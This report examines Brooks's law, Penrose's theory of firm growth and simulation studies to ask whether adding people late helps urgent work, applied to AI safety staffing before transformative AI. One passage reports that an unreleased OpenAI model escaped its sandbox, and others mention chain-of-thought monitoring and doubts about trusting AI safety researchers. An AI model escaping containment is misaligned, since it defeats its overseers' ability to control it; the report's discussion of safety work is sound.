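# Brooks's law and the limits on adding people to urgent technical work

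## Late projects, newcomers and the AI crunch period

When essential technical work falls behind schedule, its manager has four main options: add people, move the deadline, cut the scope, or ask the existing team to work longer hours. Brooks's law, which the American computer scientist Fred Brooks set down in 1975, is the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, which only those already doing the work can provide, and a larger team spends more of its time keeping everyone's work consistent.

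Software managers have argued about Brooks's law for half a century, and a similar question has recently come up about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect a short period, just before AI systems become powerful enough to transform the world, when making them safe will be far more urgent than usual. Some of these researchers want to move many more people onto safety work when that period comes. This would help only if the newcomers contribute more before the deadline than the experts lose by taking them on.

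### Brooks and OS/360

In the 1960s, Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 family of mainframe computers. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. His book of essays on managing software, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), gives the law's original wording: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He introduced it with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", which people who quote the law often leave out.

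The man-month of the title is the work that one person does in one month, a unit managers used for estimating and scheduling. Brooks accepted it as a measure of cost, since ten people for two months cost about as much as two people for ten, but he denied that it measures progress. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and do their parts without talking to each other, as in picking cotton. At the other extreme are tasks that can't be divided, such as bearing a child, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

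Right after stating the law, Brooks gave a more careful version. The number of months a project needs depends on how many of its steps must be done in sequence, and the largest useful number of people depends on how many independent subtasks it has. Both quantities vary between projects, so the law can have exceptions. Brooks still concluded that a manager can use fewer people over more months but cannot make a workable schedule by doing the reverse.

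Brooks's alternatives include moving the date and cutting the scope, but not working longer hours. He advised managers who move the date to move it far enough that the team never has to move it again. He also warned that if a manager neither moves the date nor openly cuts the scope, the team tends to trim the product silently through hasty design and incomplete testing.

### Terms

Arguments about the law tend to run several different costs together, so it helps to fix some words.

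- A newcomer is anyone who joins a team without yet knowing its systems, whatever their general skill. An engineer with twenty years at one AI company is a newcomer on her first morning at another.
- Ramp-up time runs from a newcomer's first day until they produce about as much as an established member. An engineer who starts in January and first matches her colleagues in May has a ramp-up time of four months.
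- Expert time is the hours that experienced members spend training, answering, supervising and reviewing newcomers instead of doing their own work. The afternoon a senior engineer spends explaining an undocumented tool to a new colleague is expert time.
- Coordination cost is the work of keeping people's efforts consistent, which grows as a team grows. Five people make ten pairs who might need to agree on something; ten people make 45.
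- Partitionable work is work that a manager can split into parts which people can do with little need to consult one another. Checking 5,000 transcripts for a known fault is highly partitionable. Finding out why one training run failed is much less so, because each clue determines where to look next.
- Break-even time is how long before the deadline a newcomer must start for their output to repay the expert time they use up. Suppose a newcomer takes 40 hours of expert time in the first four weeks, produces nothing in them, and from then on does work each week that would have taken an expert ten hours. The break-even time is eight weeks.
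- Absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers a team can take on in a given period and still gain from each of them. A team that gains from each of three summer recruits but would lose by taking a fourth has an absorptive capacity of three for that summer.

### What a frontier AI safety team does

A frontier AI safety team works to make AI models safe at a company that builds the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have people doing this. Most of their work falls into four categories.

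Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and what it tends to do, such as whether it lies when lying would help it finish a task. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. Alignment training changes the model by demonstrating or rewarding the behaviour its developers want. Monitoring takes place while the model is working. People and software check its actions for signs of misbehaviour, and often also check its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer.

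These kinds of work contribute to one another. Probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal state, came out of interpretability research, and companies now use them to spot and shut down dangerous conversations. Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, called this pretty standard practice. A newcomer to one part of a safety team may therefore need to learn a fair amount about the others.

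OpenAI had to do such work under pressure in the summer of 2026. An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused its frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the level of cyber capability OpenAI labels "Critical". The company's plans covered the security of its research environments, wider monitoring of chains of thought, and alignment research. In a project manager's terms, OpenAI both moved the date and put more resources into the late part of the work, though at an AI company "resources"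 can mean computing power as much as people.

### The crunch period

A crunch period is the weeks or months just before transformative AI, when safety work is most urgent. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most writers on the subject call this period "crunch time". In this report, "crunch" never refers to long working hours, its usual meaning in the software industry.

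Writers differ on how long the crunch period would last. Tyre (2021), in *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, meant a last stretch of a few months to a few years. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Slowing AI*, gave no length but placed it "shortly before critical models are deployed". In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained why the period might be short. Once AI systems do nearly all of the research at a leading AI company, she said, ten to thirty years of progress might take a year or two, or even six months. She spoke of six, twelve or eighteen months until superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

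The spread matters a great deal for newcomers. Almost anyone capable can learn a team's systems within three years and do enough work to make up for the time spent teaching them. A recruit who needs four months to ramp up won't reach full output if there are only three months, but may still do enough to be worth having.

There are signs that Cotra's mechanism has started to operate. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. This output need not translate into equally fast progress, but the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the acceleration seriously enough to call for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

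Stein-Perlman listed several reasons why extra effort would count for more in a crunch period than before it. Researchers would know better what the dangerous models look like, and could concentrate on the problems those models actually have. More powerful AI would speed up the research itself. Companies could also accept the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe, because the system would already exist. But he wrote that the size of the difference was unclear even for particular goals.

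This idea leads naturally to proposals for a surge, a rapid and temporary increase in the number of people working on a problem. One commenter on Tyre's essay suggested a network of people who have better uses for their time than alignment work now, but who would make it their main focus once someone declared crunch time. Another thought that people in neighbouring fields would join of their own accord, much as BioNTech turned from cancer research to a Covid vaccine. A third warned that unless people agree in advance who declares the crunch period and on what evidence, arguing about whether it has begun could use up much of the time available.

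The most developed plan of this sort is for the US government, which typically takes months to hire, while in a national security crisis days matter. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) proposes, among other remedies, a National AI Reserve Corps of technical experts who would already hold security clearances and whom agencies could call up in a crisis. Clearing people beforehand deals with the delay before they start work, but they would still need time to become productive. A reserve corps shortens that time only if its members also learn the agencies' systems in advance.

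For the crunch period, Cotra instead wanted companies to redirect AI labour from building more capable AI to protective work. She thought that funders who now mostly pay salaries might by then mostly buy computing time. Her plan still leaves experts with a lot to do, because nobody could be sure at the start that the AI systems doing the safety research were trustworthy. People would have to either check the results, which slows everything down, or accept them and risk handing over control. She also hoped for a pause at the brink, much as a manager might move a project's date, because she thought twelve months was too short to get everything in order.

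### How many people work on AI safety

The best-documented count dates from September 2025. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. Two half-time researchers count as one. His estimate for 2022 was 400.

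McAleese listed the organisations he knew of, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and published output, and made what he called an intuitive guess at its size. The total is probably too low, particularly for AI companies. He counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and his entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic add up to just 85 people. One commenter noticed that his figures for past years had risen with each revision and suggested that he was missing a further 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the rise. If the commenter was right, the technical field had 900 to 1,200 people in 2025.

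Counts of company staff from 2026 support a higher number. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that four AI companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their employees. That is more than four times McAleese's 85, though the two probably defined "safety" differently. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the whole field for 2026. A fair working figure is about a thousand technical people, give or take several hundred.

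The supply of would-be newcomers is large compared with that number. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed what organisations and researchers had written about hiring in the field, and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Many of these training programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One year's graduates would outnumber everyone in McAleese's count by about two to one. McAleese measured 21% annual growth among technical staff, which adds only about 125 people a year to a field of 600.

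Zurek thought that AI safety might need to grow very fast. She found a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor beginners, especially research managers, but no shortage of beginners. Organisations respond by hiring only newcomers who can contribute without much supervision. This is close to the situation Brooks described, in which many people are available but few can train them.

### Four positions

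People who have faced this choice, in software or in AI, disagree about what to do. Brooks and those who follow him hold that adding people late slows a project down, because the experts lose more work to training and coordination than the newcomers contribute before the deadline. Their critics hold that newcomers can still help a late project if they arrive early enough and the work can be divided well enough. Others would keep the team at its present size and rely on sustained overtime, working well above normal hours for weeks or months. A fourth view, specific to AI, is that computing power and access to the most capable models are scarcer than people, so extra staff would have too little to work with.

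## The case that late additions slow a project

Brooks thought that software managers plan as if everything will go well. Any single task may go well, but a large project chains many tasks end to end, and the chance that none slips is close to zero. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he compared adding people to a late project to pouring petrol on a fire. Hiring is still the obvious response when the work left, divided by the months left, requires more people than the team has.

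### Four kinds of task

Brooks sorted tasks by what happens to the finishing date as more people join.

Brooks's two extremes are picking cotton, which can be divided perfectly among workers, and bearing a child, which can't be divided at all. He thought many software tasks couldn't be divided either, because debugging is sequential. A programmer often can't see the next fault until someone has fixed the last one.

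Many other tasks can be divided, but the people doing the parts have to keep each other informed. Extra people still bring the finishing date forward, though doubling the team doesn't halve the time. When the parts depend on each other in many ways, which Brooks called complex interrelationships, the communication grows faster than each person's share of the work shrinks. The first few additions then bring the finishing date forward, later ones make no difference, and any beyond those delay it. Brooks thought building software was inherently this kind of work.

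If Brooks was right, every such task has a best team size, and a smaller team would gain from extra people who were already fully trained. New people need training, so he counted it separately from coordination.

### Training and coordination

Every newcomer has to learn the project's technology, goals, overall strategy and plan of work. Newcomers can't split this learning between them, so the total effort it takes grows in proportion to their number.

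Coordination time can grow much faster. If each person's part must fit with every other person's part, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs to keep consistent, since each person has n−1 colleagues and each pair counts once. The table adds a hypothetical case in which everyone works a 40-hour week and each pair spends one of those hours together.

| People | Pairs | Total hours a week | Hours left for other work |
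|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 120 | 114 |
| 5 | 10 | 200 | 180 |
| 10 | 45 | 400 | 310 |
| 20 | 190 | 800 | 420 |

Growing the team from 10 people to 20 adds 400 paid hours but only 110 working hours. At 30 people, the hours left for other work would fall to 330, so the last 10 people would make the team less productive.

The formula gives an upper bound on the number of pairs who must communicate, because it assumes that everyone must consult everyone else. Most organisations avoid this. If twenty people work in four groups of five and only the group leaders talk across groups, 46 pairs must communicate instead of 190. The formula also does not measure the time spent communicating, and Brooks noted that meetings of three or more people add further work.

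For small teams, the formula alone doesn't establish Brooks's law. On the same 40-hour week, five people would get less done than three only if each pair needed almost six hours together every week. That may happen while a team is redesigning something, but it would be a lot for routine work. When a small team slows down after adding people, training and the disruption of redividing the work are more likely causes.

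### Why lateness shows up at the worst time

Brooks's law is about late projects, and the timing matters because the second half of a software schedule is testing and debugging, which Brooks considered the most sequential part of the work. His rule of thumb was one third planning, one sixth coding, one quarter testing the components and early versions of the system, and one quarter testing the whole system once every component is available.

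Few of the conventionally scheduled projects Brooks examined had set aside half their time for testing, but most ended up spending that much on it. Many were on schedule until system testing began. Their managers discovered the delay when the delivery date was close and most of the remaining work was testing, which extra people can do least to speed up. Someone who joins at that point still needs full training but can take over little of the work.

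This seems the strongest part of Brooks's case, because it applies even when newcomers learn quickly. How much it applies depends on what work is left. A late project with several independent components still to write can make better use of extra people than one where the team is looking for a single fault.

### The worked example

Brooks illustrated the law with a project that falls behind early, when adding people should be most likely to help. A manager estimates a job at 12 person-months and assigns it to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team reaches the first milestone a month late, at the end of month two, but the manager insists on the original completion date.

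Suppose the manager underestimated only the first part. Nine person-months of work remain and there are two months to do them, so the manager needs four and a half people and adds two newcomers to the original three.

However able the newcomers are, one of the veterans must train them, which Brooks supposed takes a month. Only two people do project work during month three, so seven person-months of work remain at the end of it. The manager must also redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens system testing. Five trained people then have one month to do substantially more than seven person-months of work. Brooks concluded that the product arrives just as late as if nobody had joined.

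Brooks didn't estimate how much work it takes to redivide the job, and the conclusion depends on that figure. The table shows the person-months of work remaining if the manager adds nobody, if adding two people creates no extra work except training, and if redivision and extra testing take a further three person-months.

| End of month | Nobody added | Two added, training only | Two added, three more person-months lost |
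|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 (finished at 4.4 months) | 0 |

If training were the only source of delay, the newcomers would bring the finish forward by more than two weeks. Redivision and testing would have to take three person-months, a quarter of the original estimate, to cancel that gain. A second month of training by the veteran would also cancel it, because five people would then start month five with five person-months of work left and finish when the original three would have. The example is clearly sensitive to Brooks's assumption of one month's training, which Steve McConnell, who writes about software development, has objected to.

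Adding people is less likely to help when the deadline can't move. At the end of month four, the original team would have three person-months of work left. The larger team would have two, plus any work lost to redividing the tasks. If that loss was more than one person-month, the larger team would be further behind at the deadline, even if it would have finished the project sooner.

### The temptation to add more

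By the end of month three, the project looks worse than if the manager had done nothing. The original three people would have just reached the second milestone, a month late, but the team still hasn't reached it because one veteran was busy teaching. The manager now has five trained people and one month to finish at least seven person-months of work. By the same calculation that called for two more people a month ago, the project now needs at least another two.

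Each further round of additions takes another veteran away from the work and means dividing it again. Brooks called this cycle regenerative, meaning that it feeds itself, and wrote, "Therein lies madness." Managers get trapped in it because they see the disruption newcomers cause before their output, so even an addition that would have helped looks like a failure when they decide whether to add more people.

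Brooks calculated that to meet the original date, the manager would have had to add four people at once rather than two just to make up for training time, and more to cover redividing the work and testing. The team would then have at least seven members instead of three. Seven people can form 21 pairs, compared with three pairs in the original team. Brooks thought a team that size would need a different structure and division of work.

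He also considered a more pessimistic case, in which the whole project takes twice the estimated work. Eighteen person-months then remain, and finishing them in two months takes nine people, so the manager adds six. Brooks left the calculations to the reader, but had no doubt that the result would be worse and come later than if the original three had kept working to a new schedule.

The sums don't support that much confidence. Three people would need six more months and finish at the end of month eight. If one veteran trained all six newcomers in a month, 16 person-months of work would remain at the end of month three, and nine people could do that in under two months. For the larger team to finish after month eight, redividing the work, testing and coordination would have to take more than 29 person-months, which exceeds the corrected estimate of 24 for the whole job. A badly run expansion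 might add that much work. A month of training wouldn't, though one veteran may well be unable to train six people that quickly.

### Penrose's argument about growing companies

Sixteen years before Brooks's book, the economist Edith Penrose identified a similar limit in ordinary companies. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), she argued that a company's experienced managers limit how fast it can grow.

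These managers have to know and approve the company's plans, at least in outline. They can do this because they have worked together in that company, and a company cannot hire people who already have this experience. New managers acquire it by working alongside the existing ones. Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, restates Penrose's point that existing managers must spend time greeting new people even before installing and instructing them. A company that expands faster than its people can gain experience working together becomes less efficient.

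Managers who are busy with an expansion have little time to mentor recruits, so the company develops fewer new managers and has fewer to spare for its next expansion. This feedback is much like the one Brooks described. The limit loosens with time as projects end, recruits learn, and teams turn recurring problems into routines that need less of a manager's attention. Penrose was describing a limit on how fast a company can grow, so a company that paused to absorb its recruits could start growing again.

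### Tests of the Penrose effect

A company that grows fast in one period should therefore grow more slowly in the next. Economists call this prediction the Penrose effect, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, studied the conditions under which Japanese companies that had entered US industries sustained high growth from one period to the next. Rapid growth held back later growth in industries with high levels of unionisation, globalisation and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and so is mostly passed on in person. The result for tacit knowledge is what we would expect from Penrose's argument, since newcomers in those industries depend most on experienced colleagues.

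In their follow-up, *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, Tan and Mahoney (2007) found that the Penrose effect did not hold generally. They examined 118 investments by 92 Japanese companies, comparing staff growth between the first and fourth years after entry with staff growth between the fourth and seventh. For an investment that was average on the factors they studied, faster early growth went with slightly faster later growth, rather than the slower later growth that the Penrose effect predicts.

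The effect did appear where experienced people were scarce. Companies that sent few expatriates relative to the size of the new operation slowed down after growing fast, while those that sent more kept growing. Expatriates already knew the parent company and could train local recruits, so this is close to a direct test of whether expert time is the constraint, though a company might send more expatriates to an operation it already expected to grow. Rapid growth also held back later growth in unpredictable markets, where managers had more to work out for themselves and less time to teach. International experience made no clear difference.

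Tan and Mahoney called the earlier evidence "supportive, but not robust". They also pointed to studies in which US companies that franchised grew faster than those that opened their own outlets. Franchising probably helps because each outlet's owner does much of the managing, leaving less for head office.

*Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, covering 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. It repeated the analysis in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011), which followed Swedish firms over ten years. Both studies related a firm's organic growth (growth in staff other than through buying companies) to its organic growth and acquisitions the year before. They adjusted for size, age, ownership, industry and year, and for some firms having closed.

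Past organic growth held back later organic growth in both countries. The Dutch coefficient was −0.440, so ten extra percentage points of growth in one year went with about 4.4 points less in the next. The Swedish coefficient was −0.096, or about one point less. The Dutch effect was weaker in larger firms and faded quickly. When Lucini-Paioni and colleagues looked at the four previous years together, the coefficient was −0.466 for the most recent year and −0.130 for the year before.

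The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because part of the drag may come from the method. Both studies in effect compared each firm with its own average, so a year above the average had to be offset by years below it. In a short series, this tends to produce a negative coefficient even when fast growth does no harm. The bias is probably larger in the Dutch study, which had about four observations per firm, than in the Swedish study, which had about nine.

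An acquisition brings in people who already know how to work together, under managers who already know them. If a shortage of experienced managers limits growth, buying a whole team might get around it. Lockett and colleagues found that acquisitions boosted later organic growth. In the Dutch data, acquisitions reduced it slightly in the following year (coefficient −0.013), and much more in small firms, but those made two to four years earlier had a positive effect. Even a ready-made team seems to take up the attention of the people it joins at first, and a project with a few months left would lose that attention without getting the later benefit.

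All these studies measure growth in staff, not how much work is delivered by a date. A firm may also stop hiring because it has all the people it needs, or because it has used up its easiest opportunities, which Lockett and colleagues expected to matter. So the tests give moderate support to a limit on how fast firms grow, and much weaker support to the idea that training newcomers causes it.

### What the two arguments need to be true

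Brooks and Penrose both start from the premise that newcomers lack knowledge specific to the team and can get it only by taking up experts' time. Hiring more talented people doesn't solve this problem, because they would still lack that knowledge.

Penrose's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks's. A team whose experienced people limit its growth may still have a capacity to absorb newcomers that is well above zero, but Brooks's law requires that capacity to be at or near zero once a project is late. The extra coordination also continues after the newcomers have been trained, for as long as the team stays large.

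Brooks's argument that late additions delay a project, rather than just help less than expected, depends on several facts about the project. Newcomers must take so long to learn the work that they have little time left to contribute, and they must use a lot of expert time while they learn. Redividing the work must also waste much of what the team has already done, or the larger team must lose much of its time to coordination. In the example with two newcomers, one extra month of training or three person-months of disruption wipes out the whole gain. Brooks drew on his experience of managing large projects, but he didn't measure any of these quantities. Only one of his premises, that the remaining work is sequential, can make newcomers useless by itself, and a manager can often check it before hiring anyone.

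## The case that late additions can still help

Managers went on adding people to late projects long after Brooks published his law. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) cited a British study of projects that ran more than 30% over schedule or budget. About half the managers had tried to regain control by adding staff. McConnell had often recited the law himself but no longer believed it. He accepted that every project reaches a point after which extra people do harm, but he thought this point comes later than the law implies. He also thought managers can easily recognise the few circumstances in which the law applies.

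### Late compared with what?

In McConnell's example, a team plans to finish in 12 months. At month nine the manager suggests adding two people, but the developers object that the work is 75% done and newcomers would only slow them down. By month 11 the team admits it will miss the date, so the manager adds the two people and moves the release to month 14. The team releases the software in month 16, with much less in it than planned, and the developers blame the manager for breaking Brooks's law.

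The newcomers seem to have caused a delay only when month 16 is compared with month 14, a date that nobody had a sound basis for choosing. McConnell cited a survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which the average business software project overran its original schedule by 120%. With that overrun, a 12-month project takes more than 26 months, so someone who joined at month 11 would have 15 months left, which is ample time to become useful. The two newcomers in the example may well have brought the release forward, but nobody can tell without knowing when the original team would have finished alone.

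Brooks's critics have the same gap in their evidence. Unless we know when the original team would have finished, we can't conclude that adding people helped just because the project delivered. McConnell's argument weakens the support that everyday experience seems to give the law, but it doesn't show that the law is false.

His point about how managers judge the time left is stronger. He wrote that most projects are supposedly 90% complete for the last half of their duration. A team announces a three-week delay, and the manager decides not to hire because three weeks is too short to train anyone. The delays then continue for six months, and the manager regrets the decision.

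Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, explained that teams have little finished software to inspect early in a project, so they tend to measure progress by time spent. A programmer who has used 45 of her 100 days reports that the program is 45% complete, whatever its real state. The error becomes clear only when the time has nearly run out. Abdel-Hamid found this pattern in a NASA satellite project, where the estimate of work completed rose on schedule and then stalled near the end.

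But if managers are this bad at judging how much work is left, they will also struggle to recognise the point after which newcomers do harm. McConnell's advice to add staff is probably right for a typical chaotic project, which has months more to run than its manager believes. It would be wrong for the minority that really are three weeks from finishing, and managers cannot reliably tell which kind of project they have.

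### Training and redividing the work

McConnell also objected to the worked example in *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which newcomers join after two months and need a month of training. He asked how three people could have done so much in two months that it would take a whole month to explain.

McConnell's objection is persuasive if newcomers mainly have to learn what the team has produced so far. But Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, told a reader in *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) that the training time goes on the assumptions and design goals behind the code, which are scattered among the team's members. Newcomers may also have to learn the tools and the field the software is for. A programmer who has never worked on satellites could need a month of help on a satellite project that started last week. McConnell's objection works best for newcomers who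 already know the tools and the field.

Brooks's defenders can also reply that McConnell's essay leaves out the time needed to redivide and retest the work, which can decide the outcome in Brooks's example. That time probably depends on what the newcomers do. There is little to redivide if the manager gives them a component that nobody has started, but if a newcomer takes over half of somebody's unfinished component, the two of them have to agree where to split it and then test that the halves fit together.

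### The break-even condition

Jones worked out how much time a newcomer needs to make up for the work lost to training. Suppose the existing team does A days' worth of work each day and has R days until its deadline. A newcomer produces nothing during T days of training, and the experts lose a total of X days' worth of work to that training. After that, the newcomer adds N days' worth of work each day.

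Without the newcomer, the team does A × R by the deadline. With the newcomer, it does

(A × T − X) + (A + N) × (R − T)

The first bracket is the work done during training, and the rest is the work done afterwards. Multiplying out gives A × R − X + N × (R − T). This is more than A × R only if

R − T > X / N

For a late addition to help, the time left after training must be longer than the expert effort spent on training divided by the newcomer's daily output once trained. The size of the existing team doesn't affect this minimum.

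Suppose training lasts 20 working days and takes 8 days of experts' time, and the newcomer then produces 0.6 of a normal day's work each day. The newcomer needs 8 / 0.6, or 13.3, further days to make up for the experts' time. The project therefore breaks even about 33 working days, or nearly seven weeks, after training begins.

This calculation assumes that an expert's day is worth the same as anyone else's. If the rest of the team is waiting for work only the expert can do, a day of her time may be worth three ordinary days. The training then takes the equivalent of 24 ordinary days, and the newcomer needs 40 further days to make up for it, or 60 in all.

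Jones's formula leaves out the time lost to redividing and coordinating work, but these losses are easy to add. A one-off loss increases X, and a daily loss reduces N. The table uses hypothetical figures for both.

| Costs included | Days needed after training | Break-even time in working days |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Training, plus 4 days lost to redividing and retesting | 20 | 40 |
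| Training, plus 0.1 of a day lost to coordination every day | 16 | 36 |
| All of these | 24 | 44 |
| All of these, with an expert's day worth three | 56 | 76 |

If the extra coordination takes as much work each day as the newcomer produces, the team never makes up the work it lost by adding them. If the extra work is modest, newcomers make up for it in a couple of months, but a few less favourable assumptions about the same team delay that point past many deadlines. This may be why Brooks and his critics disagree so sharply.

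The newcomer in the first row who starts 33 days before the deadline only breaks even, so they have added nothing overall by then. If the same person starts 60 days before the deadline, they add 16 ordinary days of work, or none if an expert's day is worth three ordinary days.

Jones could find no data on training in software projects and did not know how long newcomers take to reach their long-term output. He suggested recording every conversation between a newcomer and the rest of the team, but noted that this would miss delays to people waiting for whoever was teaching. He thought these small delays could halt a project if many people joined at once. The formula assumes that newcomers produce nothing while they train, which is too pessimistic for anyone who can do simple tasks from the start.

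### Simulated projects

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a computer simulation that can run the same late project with and without newcomers, which nobody can do with a real project. They based it on published research and 27 interviews with project managers at five organisations.

The simulated manager first divides her estimate of the remaining work by the time left, which gives the number of people the project appears to need. How many she tries to hire depends on her willingness to change the size of the team, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she has eight people, appears to need twelve and has a willingness of 0.5, she aims for ten and lets the date slip to cover the rest. She also limits new hires so that the team doesn't grow larger than she thinks her experienced people can handle.

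Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), in *On the portability of quantitative software estimation models*, described an example project where hiring takes 40 working days and assimilation, their word for ramp-up, takes another 80. Veterans train the newcomers and get less of their own work done meanwhile. According to *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, an appendix describing a later version of the model, a newcomer's basic output in the original model is half a task a day and a veteran's is one. The model subtracts time lost to communication, which rises as the team grows.

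Abdel-Hamid and Madnick then ran one hypothetical project of 64,000 lines of code under different hiring policies.

| Hiring policy | Total person-days | Working days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the team at its planned size | 3,559 | 488 |
| Hire freely, with growing reluctance once 180 working days seem to remain | 3,795 | 430 |
| Hire freely, with growing reluctance only once 60 working days seem to remain | 4,322 | 373 |

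The most aggressive policy was the most expensive and the fastest. It cost 21% more than keeping the team at its planned size and finished 115 working days sooner. Not all of this came from late additions, because both hiring policies also let the manager add people early. The difference between the two hiring policies is a better guide to the effect of later hiring. The more aggressive one finished 57 days sooner and used 527 more person-days, or about nine person-days for each day saved, compared with about four for the earlier hiring.

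Another experiment suggests that most of the extra cost comes from communication. When everyone worked half time on the project instead of full time, the team needed twice as many people and the total cost rose by 22%. Communication caused about 90% of the increase and training only 10%. If that holds for real projects, critics of Brooks's training figures are disputing the smaller of the two costs.

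The model may overestimate what large teams can do. In *Software Process Concurrence*, Madachy notes that it treats work as interchangeable tasks, each equivalent to about 60 lines of code. Real tasks often have to wait for others. Madachy warns that in a model that considers only staff and productivity, an unlimited team could finish a project in almost no time.

*Brooks' Law Revisited* (Hsia, Hsu and Kung, 1999) simulated many projects with different sequential constraints, which limit the tasks that can start before others finish. Adding people to a late project always raised its cost, but delayed it only when these constraints were strong enough. The outcome also depended on whether enough people joined before a certain point in the project. These results are close to Brooks's own more careful version of the law.

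*A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) also found that how quickly people join, settle in and leave could raise a simulated project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. Some of that increase comes from losing experienced people, so it isn't a measure of the harm newcomers do.

All these results depend on the assumptions the researchers built into their models. A simulation can calculate what happens if newcomers produce half as much as veterans, but it can't show that they do.

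### A NASA project and other real data

Abdel-Hamid tested the model on a real project, the software that controlled the orientation of NASA's DE-A satellite. NASA expected 16,000 lines of code, 1,100 person-days and 320 working days. The software grew to 24,400 lines and took 2,200 person-days and 380 working days.

NASA had to finish the software 90 days before launch, so it could not let the date slip far. Its managers kept to the original schedule for most of the design and coding, even as the job grew, and then hired heavily near the end. The model reproduced this pattern closely. Abdel-Hamid estimated that NASA could have saved 234 person-days, about a tenth of the total, if it had estimated the job's size correctly from the start. He blamed the excess partly on the late hiring, but his 1990 paper doesn't claim that the hiring delayed the project.

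He also ran the project again with the correct size and a tighter schedule of 237 days. With a starting budget of 3,500 person-days, the simulated manager built a large team early and finished in 243 days, using 3,516 person-days. With a budget of 1,305, she kept the team small, hired rapidly towards the end, and finished in 316 days, using 2,588. Hiring early was much faster but took more labour. Neither run shows when the small team would have finished without the late hiring, which is the comparison needed to test Brooks's law.

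Records of finished projects have a similar limitation. QSM, which sells software-estimation tools, compared projects by team size, regardless of when people joined. It found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, and that on systems of under 100,000 lines of code, large teams delivered in average time or better. But large teams' software had more defects and cost from three times the average for a 50,000-line system to almost eight times for a million lines. Companies may put large teams on difficult projects, which would make the teams look worse than they are.

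The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer went too far in Communications of the ACM (2019) when he called McConnell's essay a definitive refutation of Brooks's law. Meyer drew on McConnell's later survey of published studies and cost models, which agreed that extra people can shorten a project, but by no more than about 25% of a sound time estimate, or three months on a 12-month project. This finding counts against the view that extra people never help. However, it concerns how heavily to staff a project, and someone who joins at month ten has missed most of the time in which to achieve the saving.

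### When late additions help

The first requirement is that enough time remains before the realistic finishing date, rather than the official one. Some minimum is always needed, because newcomers must save at least as much time as others spend on them. The evidence that quite late hiring can still bring the finish forward comes from simulation.

It must also be possible to divide the work when the newcomers arrive, and this can change during a project. Madachy gives the example of a ten-storey building, where nobody can build the second floor until the first is complete. When a team translates a program from one computer language to another, nearly everyone can start at once, and only the final assembly has to wait. New and complex software falls in between. In his example of a staff-records website built from scratch, the team can start only 26% of the design when it has settled 55% of the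 requirements, but 89% when it has settled 95%. People who join midway through such a project may find more to do than those who join at either end. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which McConnell cites, similarly advises starting with a few senior people and adding others once the requirements and overall design are mostly complete. Madachy's percentages are illustrative and the result about delay comes from simulation, while NASA's advice reflects practice.

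Newcomers who already know the tools and the field should need less training and produce more afterwards, and both effects shorten the break-even time. The simulations partly support this, since they show that the speed of assimilation matters. Jones judged that such newcomers need less training, but he had no data to test this.

A team can also limit the disruption by having one or two people do all the teaching. Lutz Prechelt, commenting on Jones's essay, described a practice from a book on software organisations in which one experienced member answers every newcomer's questions so that the others can work undisturbed. He added that newcomers should get tasks they can almost do alone, as a case study of one software organisation had described. Both ideas come from observing real teams, but those observations don't show whether late projects finish sooner. Brooks's own example already has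 one veteran doing all the training, so concentrating the teaching won't rescue a project delayed mainly by redividing the work. The teacher also needs to know most of the system, and is therefore likely to be one of the people the project can least spare.

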